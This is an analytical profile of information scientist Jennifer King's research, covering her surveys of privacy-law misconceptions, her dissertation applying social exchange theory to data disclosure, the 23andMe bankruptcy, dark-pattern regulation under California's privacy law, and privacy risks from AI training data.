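# Jennifer King: career and research in information privacy, from UC Berkeley to Stanford HAI

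## Early career and first privacy studies at Berkeley, to 2016

Jennifer King is an information scientist who studies why people give personal data to companies and what law and product design should do about it. She is the Privacy and Data Policy Fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Stanford HAI's profile, *Jennifer King*, lists her current subjects as AI and data policy, the use of consumer data to train AI models, the regulation of digital design, manipulative interfaces, and whether data brokers (companies that collect and sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship) comply with California privacy law. When she joined Stanford Law School in 2018, she said her research aimed to close a gap between the public's ideas about privacy and the products that technologists build (Stanford Law School, 2018). Her early work at the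 University of California, Berkeley, largely tried to measure that gap.

### From Yahoo! to Berkeley

King earned her first degree, in political science and sociology, at the University of California, Irvine. She then worked in security and product management at several internet companies, chiefly Yahoo!, before moving to Berkeley's School of Information, where she earned a master's degree and later a doctorate. In the acknowledgments to her dissertation, *Privacy, Disclosure, and Social Exchange Theory* (2018), King recalls walking into Deirdre Mulligan's office in 2005 and asking whether Mulligan could use "someone like me" in her research. Mulligan said yes, became King's co-author, and much later chaired her dissertation committee.

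For the next few years, King worked as a researcher at the Samuelson Law, Technology and Public Policy Clinic at Berkeley's law school. Her regular co-author there was Chris Hoofnagle, a consumer-privacy lawyer. According to Ponemon Institute's *Chris Jay Hoofnagle*, he had previously run the West Coast office of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. By April 2010, King had left the clinic and was a doctoral candidate. She later co-directed the Center for Technology, Society, and Policy, a Berkeley research center led by graduate students.

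According to Stanford CIS's profile, *Jen King*, she also served on two California state advisory boards, one on mobile privacy policies and one on RFID (radio frequency identification, which uses chips that respond to a nearby reader by radio). She published research on both subjects.

### Privacy as control, and what became of it

The American approach to commercial data starts from the political scientist Alan Westin's view of privacy as control. In the 1960s he defined privacy as the claim of people to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. King argues that this idea was reasonable for its time. Few organizations held digital records. People gave up information by filling in a form or answering a question, and resale was impractical when data sat on magnetic tape.

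In 1973 a federal advisory committee turned the idea into guidelines, the Fair Information Practice Principles. Under them, no organization should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to see and correct their records, data collected for one purpose should not be used for another without consent, and the record keeper should guard against misuse. Congress applied the principles to federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974, but it never wrote them into a general law for companies, passing separate laws for sectors such as banking and health care instead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees most other businesses through its authority over unfair and deceptive practices. It can act when a company breaks its own privacy policy, for example, so a company that promises little and keeps those promises faces much less risk of FTC action.

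Notice and consent, also called notice and choice, developed in this gap. It allows a company to collect data once it has published its practices and the user has agreed. The FTC promoted this as a voluntary regime. Federal law did not require firms to post a privacy policy, though almost all commercial websites did, according to the law paper *Self Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*. Notice and consent leaves out much of the 1973 principles, including any general right to see or correct one's file. King quotes the privacy expert Bob Gellman, who wrote that notice and choice "clearly falls well short" of the original standards.

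King's own objection is that notice and consent assumes a user who reads the policy, understands it, and then chooses freely, when the choice is usually to take it or leave it. She also cites a 2015 Pew Research Center survey in which only nine percent of respondents felt they had "a lot of control" over how much information was collected about them and how it was used, while half felt they had little or none. She takes this as a reason to doubt the definition of privacy as control. It seems to me a stronger reason to doubt notice and consent, since people who report having no control may still want it.

 

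California later departed from the national pattern by passing the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in 2018. The act, in force since 2020, gives Californians rights over the data that companies hold on them.

### What people thought the law did

Notice and consent depends on people knowing what a privacy policy is. In 2008 Hoofnagle and King published surveys of Californians that tested this knowledge. The first, published in May, covered everyday offline transactions. Respondents judged nine statements of the same form, such as that a company taking a pizza order may not sell the customer's address and phone number without explicit permission. These statements describe an opt-in rule, under which a company may use data only if the person agrees first. For most of the transactions, the actual rule was opt-out, which lets the company use the data unless the person objects. Hoofnagle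 made the same point to the press, in remarks that ACT (2008) reproduced.

The answers reported in Dark Reading's *Can You Pass This Privacy Quiz?* were more mixed than the headlines suggested. Only 39.5 percent of respondents knew that the pizza company could sell their details, and 56.9 percent did not know that a store could do so after a cashier asked for their phone number. But 50.9 percent were right about newspaper and magazine subscriptions, and 54.7 percent about sweepstakes. People seem to have known the rule best where they had already learned it from junk mail, though the survey did not test that explanation.

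The report on online privacy, *What Californians Understand About Privacy Online*, followed in September. Hoofnagle and King found that Californians read the words "privacy policy" as a seal of quality, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *Privacy Policies* (2008). A majority believed a site with such a policy had to delete their data on request, let them see and correct it, tell them of security breaches and help them after identity theft. A majority also thought the policy gave them a general right to sue for damages.

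This is a worse problem for notice and consent than unread fine print. If the label alone reassures people, they have no reason to open the document, and Hoofnagle and King pointed out that website operators have little incentive to correct the mistake. They proposed restricting the term "privacy policy" to businesses whose protections match what consumers expect. Some of their results are weaker than others, however. Consumer Watchdog's *Californians overestimate privacy policies protection* quotes them as saying that a majority "either doesn't know or believes" that policies prohibit the sale of data to third parties. That majority includes people who don't know either way, and the label has not necessarily given them false reassurance.

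The CCPA has since created some of the imagined rights, including the right to deletion. However, Consumer Action's *Survey Report*, published in January 2022, found that many of the 1,507 Californian adults surveyed were unaware of their rights under the Act.

### Young adults and the privacy they thought they had

Hoofnagle and King next ran a nationwide survey with the statistician Su Li and Joseph Turow, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania. They examined the claim, common at the time, that young people do not care about privacy. Disney's chief executive, Robert Iger, had made this claim in 2009.

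*How Different are Young Adults from Older Adults* (Hoofnagle, King and colleagues, 2010) is based on a telephone survey of 1,000 American internet users, which a polling firm conducted between June 18 and July 2, 2009. Response rates were 18 percent for landlines and 22 percent for cell phones, which is ordinary for such a survey, and the margin of error for the full sample was 3.6 percentage points. The age comparison used the 975 people who gave their age, about 140 of whom were between 18 and 24.

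| | Ages 18–24 | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| Have refused to give a business information | 82% | 88% |
| Want others to ask before posting a recognizable photo of them | 84% | 86% |
| Want a legal right to know what a website knows about them | 62% | 68% |
| Want a law requiring deletion of stored personal data | 88% | 92% |
| Got none of five online privacy questions right | 42% | 30% |
| Got two or fewer of the five right | 88% | 75% |

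Young adults' attitudes were close to those of adults overall, though somewhat less punitive. Fifty-four percent of young adults wanted a fine of more than $2,500 for a company that used personal information illegally, compared with 69 percent of all adults. The differences over the two proposed laws were not statistically significant, but with only about 140 young respondents, the survey could easily have missed a real difference of several points. The results are still enough to refute the claim that young people don't care about privacy.

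The larger difference was in knowledge. Every statement in the true/false quiz was false, including one that a site with a privacy policy cannot share a visitor's information without permission. Young adults averaged 1.12 correct answers out of five and everyone else 1.61, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Scores that far below chance suggest that people held mistaken beliefs rather than guessing. Some of the shortfall may come from respondents who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, since a quiz with only false statements cannot distinguish that tendency from real error. On four questions about offline transactions, young adults averaged 0.9 correct answers and everyone else 1.8. Meanwhile, half of all adults said they read privacy policies often or sometimes.

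Hoofnagle and colleagues suggested that young people who valued privacy might have shared so much because this ignorance led them to think the law was protecting them. This is plausible, but the published tables compare age groups and do not show whether the individuals who scored worst also disclosed most. The paper still reached policymakers, and the Future of Privacy Forum included it in *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers*.

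### Chips, cameras and apps

Besides the surveys on mistakes about law, King studied mistakes about technology, where users may have no policy to read and nothing to see on a screen. In *Where's The Beep?* (2008), King and McDiarmid reported interviews with nine users of RFID credit cards, transit passes and electronic passports. They chose people with different levels of technical skill and asked them to explain how the objects worked.

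Novices offered "magic" and "witchcraft" as explanations. Many interviewees reasoned from bar codes and assumed that a reader needed a clear line of sight to the chip, although radio signals generally travel in all directions. All of them expected a light or a sound when a reader picked up their card. Most did not know that a reader could do this silently and without their consent, so they had no reason to shield the card. They also overestimated how much personal data the cards stored, imagining that a credit card's chip held their home address or social security number. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these beliefs were, and King and McDiarmid called the work exploratory. The interviews do establish a difficulty for notice and consent, because people cannot agree to an exchange when nothing signals that it is taking place.

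From 2005, San Francisco installed 71 street cameras, mainly in high-crime areas, to deter crime, especially violent crime, and to supply evidence to the police. Nobody watched the footage live. A city ordinance required an evaluation, and King, Mulligan and Raphael (2008), in *CITRIS Report*, examined whether the cameras served their intended purposes. King was the research specialist on the team, and Steven Raphael, of Berkeley's public policy school, handled the crime statistics.

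The team interviewed more than thirty officials and users of the system and analyzed 59,706 crime reports from January 2005 to January 2008. Because the city had not assigned the camera sites at random, the researchers compared changes in crime near the cameras with changes farther away, crimes in public with crimes indoors, and camera sites with similar places that had none. The executive summary from CITRIS (2008) reports no evidence of an effect on violent crime. Homicides fell near the cameras and rose farther away, a pattern that could suggest displacement but was consistent with chance. Property crime did fall. Serious felonies within 100 feet of a camera fell by 24 percent, and the whole effect on property crime came from larceny theft, which includes pickpocketing and thefts from cars. All three comparisons showed changes in the same direction, which makes the result fairly convincing.

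The footage was disappointing as evidence. By August 2008 the police had requested it 120 times, and it had helped them charge a suspect in six cases. Images were poor, particularly at night, and often too choppy to show a license plate. Some of the people the team interviewed also believed that the police were losing testimony because witnesses assumed the cameras had caught everything and stayed silent, but the evidence for this is anecdotal.

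King's 2011 study of Facebook apps, with Airi Lampinen and Alex Smolen, gave reason to doubt that better explanations would clear up these misunderstandings. Outside developers made many of the games and quizzes on Facebook, and users who installed one exposed their profile information to another company with its own data practices. The researchers ran their survey as a Facebook app and paid special attention to respondents who understood how apps obtained data.

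More than ninety percent of respondents said they were uncomfortable with the apps' access to their information once the researchers had explained it, according to CITRIS's *Study shows most Facebook users are concerned with app data-sharing* (2011). The explanation may have prompted some of that discomfort, and people willing to take a survey through an app do not represent all Facebook users. The experts did not manage their apps better than other respondents, although the team had expected them to. People who had read privacy policies or on-screen warnings did not know more, worry more or act differently either.

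This is hard to reconcile with the previous year's suggestion that ignorance explained careless behavior. "This data suggests that education may not be enough," King said. People who had already suffered from a loss of privacy, for instance because a boss or a parent had seen something not meant for them, were both better informed and more concerned. King thought designers might learn from what such experiences teach people. A simpler explanation for the experts' behavior is that Facebook gave users no detailed controls over third-party apps, so even well-informed users could withhold their data only by doing without the app.

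In *Smartphones and Privacy Expectations* (2012), King noted that developers on both Android and iOS could copy a user's contacts, text messages and photos. Google and Apple relied mainly on contracts to restrict what developers did with the data, and these protected users only if someone enforced them. In her dissertation, King placed some of her earlier work among studies that ask whether users are comfortable with a company's practices. She had come to think that such studies left out the relationship between users and companies, especially which side had the power to set the terms.

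## The doctoral research on why people give companies their data, 2015 to 2019

King studied that relationship in her doctorate. She argued that most researchers had explained why people give companies personal information in terms of individual psychology: how people weigh risks, which biases distort their judgment, and how a screen's design steers it. Her thesis was that the company's power over the terms also affects what people disclose, and that some choices that look irrational make sense given that power.

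King's dissertation committee included Mulligan and Coye Cheshire, who studied social exchange and spent hours with King working out how to apply the theory to privacy. The other members were the computer scientist David Wagner and the political scientist Steven Weber. The Center for Technology, Society, and Policy, where King was in residence in 2016–17, funded part of the research. She filed the dissertation in May 2018, shortly before moving to Stanford. It was runner-up for the 2019 dissertation award of the iSchools, an international association of information schools.

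### The privacy paradox and social exchange

King wanted to explain why people say they value privacy yet keep using services that collect much of their data, a pattern usually called the privacy paradox. Susan Barnes, a communication scholar, introduced the phrase in 2006 while writing about teenagers who posted freely online.

Researchers had already offered several explanations. Some described a "privacy calculus", in which people deliberately trade risks against benefits. Alessandro Acquisti and other behavioral economists replied that people make these trades badly because they rarely know what a company will do with their data, and that companies can exploit this uncertainty. Hoofnagle blamed mistaken beliefs about the law, but also pointed out that leaving a service can make people worse off, and King built on this second point. If someone dislikes Google's data collection but knows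 of no search engine nearly as good, it isn't very paradoxical for them to use Google.

King used social exchange theory, which explains dealings between parties by what each gives and gets, and by who depends on whom. Sociologists, chiefly George Homans, Peter Blau and Richard Emerson, developed it to study small groups. In Emerson's account of power, which matters most here, one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. A party with few alternatives is more dependent, and the less dependent party tends to get the better terms. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it.

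The theory also distinguishes forms of exchange. In a negotiated exchange, both sides know the terms in advance. In a reciprocal exchange, such as lending a neighbor a lawn mower, nobody specifies what will be given in return. A generalized exchange involves at least three people, and the giver expects nothing back from the recipient, as when someone donates blood. People can enter a negotiated exchange without much trust if they have an assurance. An assurance is anything outside the two parties that makes a promise seem safe to rely on, such as a law, anonymity or a company's reputation.

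King compared this with two theories of privacy. She thought the theory of privacy as control had little to offer someone facing a company that dictates the terms. She preferred contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. For instance, a patient can expect a doctor to consult a specialist about a diagnosis, but not to tell the patient's employer.

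King adopted Nissenbaum's test for deciding when a disclosure violates privacy, but she worried about the origin of the norms it relies on. Companies had spent twenty years making disclosure normal, so a disclosure might conform to a norm that they, as the stronger party, had largely created. Nissenbaum's theory partly addresses this by allowing people to criticize norms that harm fairness or other social values. King saw social exchange theory as a way to identify which norms deserve such criticism, by examining who depends on whom.

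On King's account, a company helps to create the lack of good alternatives to its service, for example by tying search to email and a calendar, and can then demand more data as leaving gets harder. A defender of the privacy calculus could say that none of this requires a new theory, because people can weigh the lack of a good alternative like any other disadvantage of refusing. That is partly right, but it treats the disadvantage as given and leaves out the company's role in creating it.

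### Twenty interviews

King first wanted to find out whether people saw their dealings with companies as exchanges at all. She interviewed twenty people for about an hour each. Ten were customers of 23andMe, which analyzes a saliva sample for ancestry and inherited disease risks, and ten were women who used apps to track their pregnancies. She also asked everyone except a former Google employee about their search engine. Eighteen of those nineteen mainly used Google, and most had done so for at least ten years. King recruited the participants through two local websites in Berkeley, and most were highly educated. Their answers can suggest explanations but can't show how common an attitude is.

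The participants described something close to a negotiated exchange. They knew roughly what they were giving and getting, and they felt little attachment to the companies. One man said he had a closer relationship with his toolbag than with Google. King acknowledged that "negotiated" doesn't quite fit, because the company writes the terms and the customer can only accept them or leave.

When King asked people what had made them comfortable, they mostly mentioned informal assurances: app store ratings, a friend's recommendation, a professional-looking website, or the belief that they were anonymous in a very large database. Few brought up the law themselves. When she raised it, six of the ten pregnancy-app users said that a law did or might protect what they had entered. Four of them suggested HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which did not cover these apps. King had found the same kind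 of mistake in her earlier surveys.

Power came up mainly in connection with Google. Over half of the participants sounded resigned, saying that other search engines were worse or collected the same data. Those who also used Gmail and Google's calendar dreaded the work of switching. The pregnancy-app users described no imbalance of power. They gave the app little more than a due date and an email address, and they could delete it and install another.

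Emerson's theory predicts this contrast, but the contrast also limits King's thesis. A lack of alternatives does not explain why the app users disclosed information too; most of them thought they were getting a good deal.

If power can work without anyone noticing it, asking people how powerful they feel is an unreliable way to measure it. People may feel in control of a relationship when they have very little power in it, and this was arguably true of 23andMe's customers.

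### 23andMe and its customers

King published the 23andMe interviews separately and presented them in November 2019 at CSCW, a major conference on computer-supported cooperative work. The customers she interviewed considered their DNA much less personal than their searches. One called DNA "little pieces of numbers and letters". They felt that searches recorded their worries, plans and embarrassing questions over many years, while DNA described a body and revealed little about the person. One woman hid her search history from her husband but had given her DNA to a company without much concern.

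To a privacy researcher, this ranking is backwards, since DNA identifies a person permanently and partly identifies their relatives. But the participants feared that a company would draw conclusions about them and use these to influence them more than they feared being identified, and search data was much better suited to that kind of influence in 2017. Their ranking seems to me quite defensible given the uses they knew of, but it was a poor guide to what someone might do with the data later.

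The other strong influence was the chance to contribute to research. 23andMe invited customers to let it use their genetic data and survey answers in studies, some with universities and drug companies. In *Becoming Part of Something Bigger*, King identified the belief that this served the public good as a key motive, along with the assumption of anonymity. In exchange theory terms, customers were making a generalized exchange in addition to the one they had paid for. The customers King asked said they would not mind if a drug company profited from their data and they got nothing, as long as somebody benefited from the drug.

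King was less comfortable with this. In her account of the study for Stanford CIS, she wrote that customers generally could not choose which project used their DNA, so it might help to develop a medicine or a consumer product. Federal law barred employers and health insurers from discriminating based on genetic tests, but it did not cover some other kinds of insurance. Relatives who had never consented were also exposed. In 2018, after King's interviews, police identified the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer, through a third cousin's DNA, although he had never taken a consumer test. King thought the case might have made the risks more vivid to her participants. She also wrote that customers had only the companies' promises to rely on.

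Attackers breached 23andMe in 2023, and in March 2025 the company, once valued at $6 billion according to Fortune (2025), entered bankruptcy. The drugmaker Regeneron won the company's auction in May with a $256 million bid and promised to honor the existing privacy policies. More than two dozen states still sued to stop the deal, according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025). They argued that genetic information is unlike the property that normally changes hands in a bankruptcy.

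The bidding reopened, and Regeneron lost to TTAM Research Institute, which bid $305 million. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up the nonprofit that May. The bankruptcy court approved the sale on June 27, with privacy protections that the Missouri Attorney General (2025) credited to a coalition of states. California still objected that 23andMe could not sell Californians' genetic data without their consent. A federal appeals court refused to halt the sale while that challenge continued, according to 23andMe's lawyers in Paul, Weiss' *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*. TTAM completed the purchase of the testing and research businesses on July 14, 2025, as 23andMe reported in *TTAM Research Institute, A Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation, Completes The Acquisition* (2025).

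King commented on the bankruptcy and the Regeneron bid in the press. That October, she told Bloomberg Law that 23andMe's breach differed from others because sequenced DNA is "irreplaceable and immutable", in a remark that Stanford HAI reproduces. This also bears on her theory of power, because Emerson listed withdrawal as one way for a weaker party to restore the balance, but leaving does not undo a breach. One of her interviewees had already seen the problem when he said he would drop 23andMe if it shared his data commercially, but that leaving would make little sense because the company would already have the data.

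### A fictional fitness device

King's experiments isolated one element of power, the customer's ability to refuse to hand over particular data. In September 2017, 250 American adults on a paid survey site read about the WearMe, an imaginary $99 wristband that tracked heart rate, steps, body temperature, sleep and location. In the terms of use, the 122 people in the optional group read that they could choose which types of body and location data the device tracked, while the 128 in the mandatory group read that they had to let it track everything it requested. Both groups then rated the company and their relationship with it.

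King reported the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. The last column below gives the corresponding chance that a randomly chosen person from the optional group gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the mandatory group, assuming ratings in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread.

| Rating | Cohen's d | Chance that the optional-group member scores higher |
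|---|---|---|
| Control over disclosure | 0.93 | 74% |
| Fairness | 0.51 | 64% |
| Own power in the relationship | 0.32 | 59% |
| Trust in the company | 0.27 | 58% |

The first figure comes from the difference between two random people, one from each group. That difference averages 0.93 standard deviations, and because both people vary, it has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Dividing 0.93 by 1.41 gives 0.66, and about 74 percent of a normal curve lies below that point. With no effect the chance would be 50 percent, so the result for trust is slightly above even odds.

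The largest effect was on people's confidence that they could control which data they disclosed, but it is the least informative. The optional group had just read that they could choose, so the difference mainly shows that they had read that sentence. The fairness result is more interesting because the terms never mentioned fairness.

The smaller effects are fragile. King's p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Such tests are legitimate for a directional hypothesis, but the more common two-sided test would give her general trust result a p-value of about .09, above the usual threshold of .05. One hypothesis she counted as supported reached only p ≤ .10 even as reported. She also ran four regression models for each outcome to control for other factors, and the effect on trust disappeared in two of them. This is not decisive,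 because one of the models controlled for how likely people said they were to use the device, a question they answered after reading the terms. If the terms changed that answer, the model would have removed part of the real effect.

King had also run an earlier version of the study in July 2017, with about 110 people, and found small effects that were not significant. She decided that the sample was too small and that people were losing sight of the terms, which they had to scroll down to see again. For the second run she moved the terms to the top of every page of questions about the device. King disclosed all this, and her reasons were sensible, but changing a study after a disappointing result and running it again gives a researcher a second chance to get a significant result by luck. A third run with the final layout would have tested whether that had happened.

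A sample of 110 would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as 0.93, so if perceived control was among the failures, the small sample cannot explain it. More likely, many people had missed or forgotten the terms. The second run's layout kept the terms on display, which real companies don't do while customers use a product, so its results may show how people react to terms they can't overlook.

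A larger problem is that nobody in the experiment disclosed anything to the imaginary company. The abstract for *Integrating Privacy, Personal Disclosure, and Social Exchange Theory* (King, 2019), a talk on the work at Indiana University, described a test of people's "propensity to disclose", but the closest main rating to that was the one about control. King separately asked how comfortable people were with disclosing their location to the company. Both groups were slightly uncomfortable, with no significant difference between them. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that optional terms make a relationship seem fairer, but weak evidence about whether people would hand over more data.

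### Assurances that did not reassure

In the autumn of 2017 King tested the assurances that had seemed important in the interviews. Study 2A used the mandatory terms and Study 2B used the optional ones. In each study, a control group saw only the terms, while three other groups also read that the law protected their data, that the company anonymized it for other uses, or that over a million people used the device. King predicted that each statement would increase trust and people's sense of control over disclosure, but none did so significantly in either study.

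The samples were reasonably large, at 515 and 527 people, though the dissertation is inconsistent about which study had which number. With about 130 people per group, King would very probably have detected an effect as large as the one on fairness, but she could easily have missed one as small as the effect on trust.

King considered several explanations, including flaws in the design, entrenched cynicism about companies, and the possibility that the scenario involved too little risk or that she had measured risk badly. Low risk is plausible because King had told everyone that the company followed standard industry practices and did not use the data for advertising. She did this to keep other worries from affecting the results, but it also left fewer worries for an assurance to relieve. Cynicism is plausible too, since a company's one-sentence claim about itself is much weaker than a friend's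 recommendation. The interviews also have a weakness, because people who explain afterwards why they trusted a company may be finding reasons for a choice they made out of convenience.

### Why more choice was not the remedy

King denied that the results of Study One supported offering customers more choices as a solution. Even when terms were optional, the company still decided what the choices were, so the terms were not equal. Both groups thought the company had more power than they did.

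She also took seriously an experiment by Laura Brandimarte, Acquisti and George Loewenstein, who found that people disclosed more when they had more control over what they released, which could put them at greater risk. Together with King's result on fairness, this suggests that a company could use optional settings to make an unequal relationship feel fairer and so collect more data.

Her proposed remedies therefore relied less on individual decisions. She wanted to ban some kinds of data collection, curb data brokers, require opt-in, and rethink consent. The first two would protect people who never read the terms or have little choice but to accept them. They would also need legislation, so King drew on another of Emerson's ways to correct an imbalance, in which weaker parties form a coalition. She cited the political scientist Priscilla Regan, who found that American privacy advocates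 had most often won new laws, such as the 1988 limits on employers' use of lie detectors, when they allied with groups outside the privacy field.

Opt-in is harder to reconcile with King's own evidence. 23andMe already asked customers to opt in before it used their DNA for research or matched them with relatives. Customers told her this made them feel in control, and they agreed readily while knowing little about the risks. Opt-in would still protect people who ignore the settings, because their data would not be used unless they agreed. But it protects those who agree only as far as they understand what they are agreeing to, which is presumably why King also wanted to rethink consent.

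## From Stanford Law School to Stanford HAI, 2018 to 2024

On May 8, 2018, Stanford Law School appointed King Director of Consumer Privacy at its Center for Internet and Society (CIS), which studies how new technologies and the law affect each other. Her job was to lead the center's consumer privacy research. Albert Gidari, its Consulting Director of Privacy, worked mainly on government surveillance and cross-border data, so King's appointment expanded the center's work on commercial privacy. Barbara van Schewick, the law professor who directed the center, said that King's expertise in technology, human-computer interaction and public policy would advance interdisciplinary research and contribute to public debate.

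King held the post until 2020. By March 2021 she was the Privacy and Data Policy Fellow at HAI, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2021) introduced her as a speaker with that title. She remains a non-residential fellow of CIS.

The two jobs differ mainly in their audience. CIS is part of a law school, and it teaches law students as well as doing research. At HAI, King writes largely for legislators and regulators, and Stanford HAI lists issue briefs, policy briefs and testimony to Congress among her work. Such papers mostly draw policy conclusions from existing research, so they need different scrutiny from her experiments.

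### Alternatives to notice and consent

While at CIS, King worked with the World Economic Forum on possible replacements for notice and consent. Designers, lawyers, researchers, companies and civil society groups contributed, some of them at workshops in San Francisco. The project led to the Forum's *Redesigning Data Privacy* (2020).

In *Redesigning Data Privacy*, her summary for CIS, King wrote that the problem could no longer be left to lawyers, policymakers and engineers alone, because it concerns how people interact with technology. Nobody can keep up with the number of notices, and a sensor in a street or a kitchen may have no screen to show one on. King again objected to take-it-or-leave-it terms, and wrote that people need to be able to withdraw consent later. The executive summary, which Digital Watch's *Redesigning data privacy* (2020) reproduces, calls consent "illusory" and adds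 that permission given at one moment allows everything that happens to the data afterwards.

King discussed the alternatives in a talk that May, which Scott (2020) summarized in *Event recap* for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Two of them would spare individuals from making constant decisions. A personal user agent is software that coordinates someone's data and privacy choices across many services, much as a password manager handles logins. A data trust would move control of data from individuals to a community. In particular, King mentioned genetic data, which relatives share.

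Most of the other ideas asked something of designers, companies or lawmakers:

- Policymakers would use data visualization tools to learn more about how people interact with computers.
- Designers would consider marginalized communities from the start.
- Cities and companies would find ways to accommodate people who do not want devices to record them in public.
- Companies would explain what happens to people's data, who controls it and which decisions it guides.
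- Governments would reward responsible uses of data instead of relying on prohibitions and penalties.
- Legislators would limit widespread public surveillance.
- An independent body would develop measures of the harm that particular uses of data cause.

Some of these, such as better explanations, which are still a form of notice, would do little about the imbalance of power that King described in her dissertation. The preference for incentives also fits poorly with the dissertation, in which she wanted to ban some kinds of data collection. It may not have been her own first choice, since she presents it in her summary as a theme that emerged from the participants, who included companies.

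The discussion after her talk raised a conflict between data trusts, which would pool data indefinitely, and privacy rules, which commonly limit the use of data to the purpose for which a company collected it. Jana Gooth, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, said that European law was still based on notice and consent and had no provisions on design.

King was blunter in June 2021, when she spoke to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to Bracy's *Rethinking notice and consent*, she called the present system a "farce" and said its law and design both needed an overhaul.

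### Dark patterns and the California Privacy Rights Act

Some consent screens use dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. By 2021 King had studied dark patterns for more than ten years, partly as an expert witness with the FTC and state governments. She co-directs the Dark Patterns Tip Line, a Stanford repository.

In November 2020 California voters approved the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which amended the CCPA. The CCPA already let people opt out of the sale of their data, but *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024) explains that a business could frustrate them with a confusing process. The CPRA prohibited dark patterns in the opt-out process. It defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making, or choice". The act also changed the meaning of consent.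 The lawyer Christopher Savage quotes the rule in *"Dark Patterns" Make Their Appearance in California's New Privacy Law*: "agreement obtained through the use of dark patterns does not constitute consent".

King was among the presenters at a public meeting of California's privacy regulator in March 2022, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2022). Mondaq's *California Privacy Protection Agency Reminds Us That Dark Patterns Are Illegal* describes an advisory that the agency issued in September 2024. Under the advisory, a website asking to use someone's personal data may offer "Accept All" and "Decline All", because refusing is as easy as agreeing, but not just "Yes" and "Ask me later", which let the user put off the question but not refuse.

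King analyzed the act with Adriana Stephan, an independent researcher. In *Regulating Privacy Dark Patterns in Practice* (2021), they called it the first American legislation to regulate dark patterns explicitly. They thought other lawmakers could copy its definition because it is based on a design's outcome rather than the designer's intent. This means regulators don't have to prove what the designer intended.

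Deciding which outcomes are illegitimate is harder. Every advertisement tries to influence a choice, and a company may honestly persuade people that sharing data is worthwhile. In *Privately Policing Dark Patterns*, Dickinson (2023) notes that persuasion is hard to distinguish from deception and that the techniques keep changing. He would let judges decide case by case under state private law. *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design* (Gunawan, Hartzog and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics have also called the legal definitions too broad.

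King and Stephan recommended adopting performance-based standards. Sauntharya Manikandan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, explains that under the version law professor Lauren Willis proposed, regulators set objectives and companies have to evaluate their designs against them. For instance, a regulator could require that most people who press "agree" can say afterwards what they agreed to. This test would rule out misleading screens without limiting how many people a company could persuade honestly.

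Measuring comprehension works less well for coercion. A user may understand exactly what they are agreeing to and consent only because the app will not work otherwise. King and Stephan recognized that many dark patterns involve no deception, and they wanted to expand the FTC's authority to include coercion and manipulation. Regulators would still have to decide how much pressure is too much, which they cannot do by measuring comprehension.

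### How AI changes privacy risk

At HAI, King began to apply these criticisms to AI. In February 2024, she published the white paper *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* with Caroline Meinhardt, HAI's policy research manager and a former consultant on China's development and regulation of technology. They argued that existing privacy laws would affect AI but would not adequately control the data that developers use to build it.

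King and Meinhardt predicted that AI would increase the demand for personal data and give companies a reason to keep anything that might prove useful. Large technology companies already had huge stores of consumer data, while newer developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had to get data elsewhere. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Are we hallucinating about privacy and AI*, called AI's demand for data "unarguable". King and Meinhardt were a little more careful, citing research in which smaller, well-chosen datasets gave similar performance to larger ones.

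Some of the risks they described extend older ones. Companies already profiled people to set insurance rates or screen job applicants, and AI lets them do so on a larger scale. Other risks come from how the systems work. A model can memorize personal details in its training data and reveal them to a stranger. People also type confidential information into chatbots, and the company may store it or train on it further.

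King and Meinhardt borrowed a distinction from the researchers Mehtab Khan and Alex Hanna between data subjects, whose information is in the training data, and model subjects, about whom the model makes decisions. The two groups need not overlap, since a model trained on other people's records can estimate the health of someone who never gave the developer any data. A right of deletion does not help that person, who has no record to delete. This is the white paper's best argument for going beyond individual rights, because even a perfectly informed person who exercised every right could not prevent the harm.

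Their claim about society as a whole is harder to test. They argued that constant data collection makes people feel that privacy is already lost, which weakens the expectation of privacy that norms and laws depend on. This resembles King's earlier worry that companies can create the norms people use to judge them.

### Why existing laws fall short

The Fair Information Practice Principles dealt with government records, and governments often have good reasons to collect data without asking, such as levying taxes. King and Meinhardt argued that applying the same approach to companies had made collection by default seem normal. The principles also assume that people know who holds their data, but people often don't know when data brokers or developers who scrape websites have it. They give people rights mainly after collection, when they have to find the company and make a request.

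Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, goes further: it requires companies to collect only the data they need and restricts new uses of that data. But consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing data. Another, "legitimate interest", can let a company proceed unless the person objects. In 2023 Meta moved its behavioral advertising to this ground, and Facebook and Instagram users who wanted to object had to submit an online form.

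In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority demanded that OpenAI block Italian users from ChatGPT, because it considered the company's collection of user data for training unlawful. OpenAI responded with a new notice, age verification and a form for opting out of training. It also let users erase information they considered inaccurate, but said that correcting inaccuracies was technically impossible. The authority restored access, continued its investigation and concluded in January 2024 that ChatGPT breached the GDPR. The regulator could shut out a leading AI company, but much of what users gained was another notice and opt-out form.

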